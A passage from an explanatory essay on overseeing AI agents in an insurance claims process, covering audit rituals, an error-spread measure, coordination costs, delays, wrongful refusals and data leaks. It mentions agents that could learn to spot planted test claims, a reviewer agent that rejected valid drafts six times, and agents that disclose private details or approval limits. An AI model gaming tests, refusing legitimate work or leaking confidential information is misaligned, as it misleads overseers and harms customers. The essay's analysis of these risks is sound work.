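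Auditors face the same difficulty. In *The Audit Society*, the accounting scholar Michael Power describes an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, as it spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. He calls audits "rituals of verification". He worries that auditors often check whether an organisation has a system of controls, not whether its work is good, and that organisations then rearrange their work to make it easy to audit. Josephine Maltby, in *There is no such thing as audit society*, rejects the label "audit society", though she grants that it has been extraordinarily successful. The insurer can have this problem even if the label doesn't fit society as a whole.

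Suppose the head of claims sets a target for audit coverage, the share of important changes with a valid lease and evidence. The agents could reach 100% by attaching a photograph to every payment, and the insurer might still overpay as often as before.

Zhu also proposes a measure that is harder to satisfy with paperwork. It tracks how far errors spread:

E = (invalid results further down the line) ÷ (faults planted or found earlier).

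The insurer could plant 20 false damage summaries in test claims. If they lead to 12 wrong estimates and 3 wrong payment approvals, E is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. If a new rule about comparing photographs cuts this to 4 wrong estimates and no wrong approvals, E falls to 0.2, and the insurer has good reason to think the rule helps. Agents could still learn to recognise test claims, so the insurer would need to keep changing them.

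### The coordination ratio

A rule that works may still cost more than it is worth. Zhu measures the burden with a coordination ratio:

χ = (routing + handoffs + review + supervision) ÷ productive work,

where every term is a cost. Routing covers choosing agents and assigning tasks. A ratio of 0.5 means that the organisation spends 50p on coordination for every £1 it spends on the work itself.

In an invented costing of the kitchen claim, the agents spend 40p on reading the policy, studying the photographs and pricing the repair. Routing adds 2p, handoffs 6p, review by another agent 8p and supervision 4p, a further 20p in total. The insurer could also have a person spend five minutes on the claim, which would cost £2 at £24 an hour.

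| Who reviews | Average coordination cost per claim | Coordination ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Agents only | £0.20 | 0.5 |
| Agents, plus a person on one claim in ten | £0.40 | 1.0 |
| Agents, plus a person on every claim | £2.20 | 5.5 |

Zhu doesn't specify whether review includes people's time, but leaving it out would hide by far the largest cost in this example. The ratio can also be misleading. If the insurer found a model that did the productive work at half the price, the ratio would double even though coordination still cost the same. The ratio works best for comparing ways of organising the same work with the same models.

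It also doesn't show whether the checking is worthwhile. For that, the insurer has to estimate what it would lose without it. The kitchen overpayment was £3,900, the difference between the £4,800 it paid and the £900 that a corner of the floor should have cost. If reviewers notice 39% of such errors, as the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment did, and a share p of claims contain one, then checking a claim saves an average of

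p × 0.39 × £3,900 = p × £1,521.

This exceeds the £2 cost of the check when p is more than about one in 760. The insurer can use the random sample of claims to find out whether overpayments are that common.

That calculation covers only the insurer's own money. A wrong refusal saves the insurer money and leaves the customer to pay for the floor, so an insurer that considered only its own losses might check every payment and never check a refusal. Regulators and courts can change that by making wrong refusals expensive for the insurer. Otherwise, the insurer has to count the customer's loss as its own.

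### What review and records have cost in practice

Waites reports an average of $0.29 in model fees for each completed project, including drafting and both kinds of review. Including failed and abandoned projects, total spending was $149.22, or about $0.46 for each of the 327 completed projects. Waites considers $500 a more realistic total once planning and development are included, or about $1.53 per completed project, but this still excludes labour. Labour was probably the main expense, since people specified the tasks, supplied the sources and read the results throughout.

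The system used about 469,000 tokens per project. Its costs stayed low partly because the agents kept rereading the same sources, so 83% of all tokens came from a cache, a store of text that the model had already processed. An insurer whose claims each have different documents may save less. Waites didn't measure what the system's documents would have cost to produce without reviewers, so the figures show that review can be affordable but not how much it adds to the cost.

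In two experiments, Relic's rule-making teams and Agachan and colleagues' hierarchical teams each used over 50% more tokens than similar teams without those controls, but only Relic's teams did better work. So spending tokens on review makes more sense when the reviewer has something definite to check.

Chen and colleagues found that fuller records make failures easier to trace. Their tests didn't measure the expense of storing and protecting every input, which the insurer has to weigh against that gain.

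Requiring readable messages may also reduce performance, because a company that insists on plain English loses any gains from the compressed formats that Reid and colleagues describe.

### Delay and wrongly refused work

Some of these safeguards delay help for the customer with the wet kitchen. Each round of review has to wait for the one before, and Waites's projects needed more than four rounds on average. Under Zhu's design, risky decisions also wait when no person or other approved reviewer is available. Zhu accepts the loss of round-the-clock decisions to keep people in control. If a pipe bursts on a Friday night, the floor may go on soaking until Monday. The insurer could limit the harm by approving a rule in advance that lets agents hire drying equipment at once, since it can cancel the hire. Only the payment for the floor would then have to wait.

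Strict rules also stop legitimate work. The late £900 payment that failed because a lease had expired was a mild case, because the reviewer could ask for a new lease. In a more awkward case, Waites's system tried to describe its own features, and the Corroborator rejected six drafts in a row. Some of the features they described did exist, but the documents available to the Corroborator didn't show them. People fixed this by improving the documents, without changing the system.

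Waites counts these rejections as correct, which is reasonable for a technical paper, but similar rejections could be unfair to insurance customers. Someone who paid cash for tiles ten years ago may have no receipt, and an elderly customer may not know how to send photographs. A rule that blocks every payment without standard evidence would turn honest people away, probably most often those with the fewest documents. If it wrongly stopped 2% of the insurer's 600 daily claims, a person would need to recheck 12 claims a day.

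Zhu recommends measuring both wrongful denials and emergency overrides, which let someone bypass the rules. The two figures are best read together, because denials can fall when staff override the rule dozens of times a day. In that case the insurer still has the rule on paper but no longer follows it, much as Meyer and Rowan would predict. The insurer would do better to accept other kinds of evidence, such as a surveyor's visit.

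### Data that records expose

A complete record of the kitchen claim contains photographs of the inside of a home, the owner's address and perhaps the dates when she will be away, so it would help a burglar as well as an auditor. Zhu's log stores links and hashes instead of the photographs, but even a list of who claimed for what, and when, can reveal a lot. The log is also meant to be permanent, which conflicts with deleting a customer's details. Zhu mentions the option of removing the sensitive content and leaving a marker to show that an entry was there. Encryption, time limits on storage and regular checks on who has access would also help, but Zhu's design doesn't yet specify these in detail.

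Agents can also leak information through conversation. Reid and colleagues report that agents told to keep something private often disclose it while trying to be useful, for example by passing on when a third person is free. Agents may also reveal private information when they explain their decisions. If the insurer's agent tells the repair firm's agent that it can't approve £5,100 because its limit is £5,000, the reason is honest and clear, but the repair firm's agent now knows the limit and may well submit its next estimate at £4,990.

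The insurer can reduce this risk by sending the full explanation to its own log and telling the repair firm only yes or no. But Reid and colleagues warn that the other side can also learn from a pattern of refusals and concessions. After a few months of having £5,100 refused and £4,900 accepted, the repair firm would have a fair idea of the limit.
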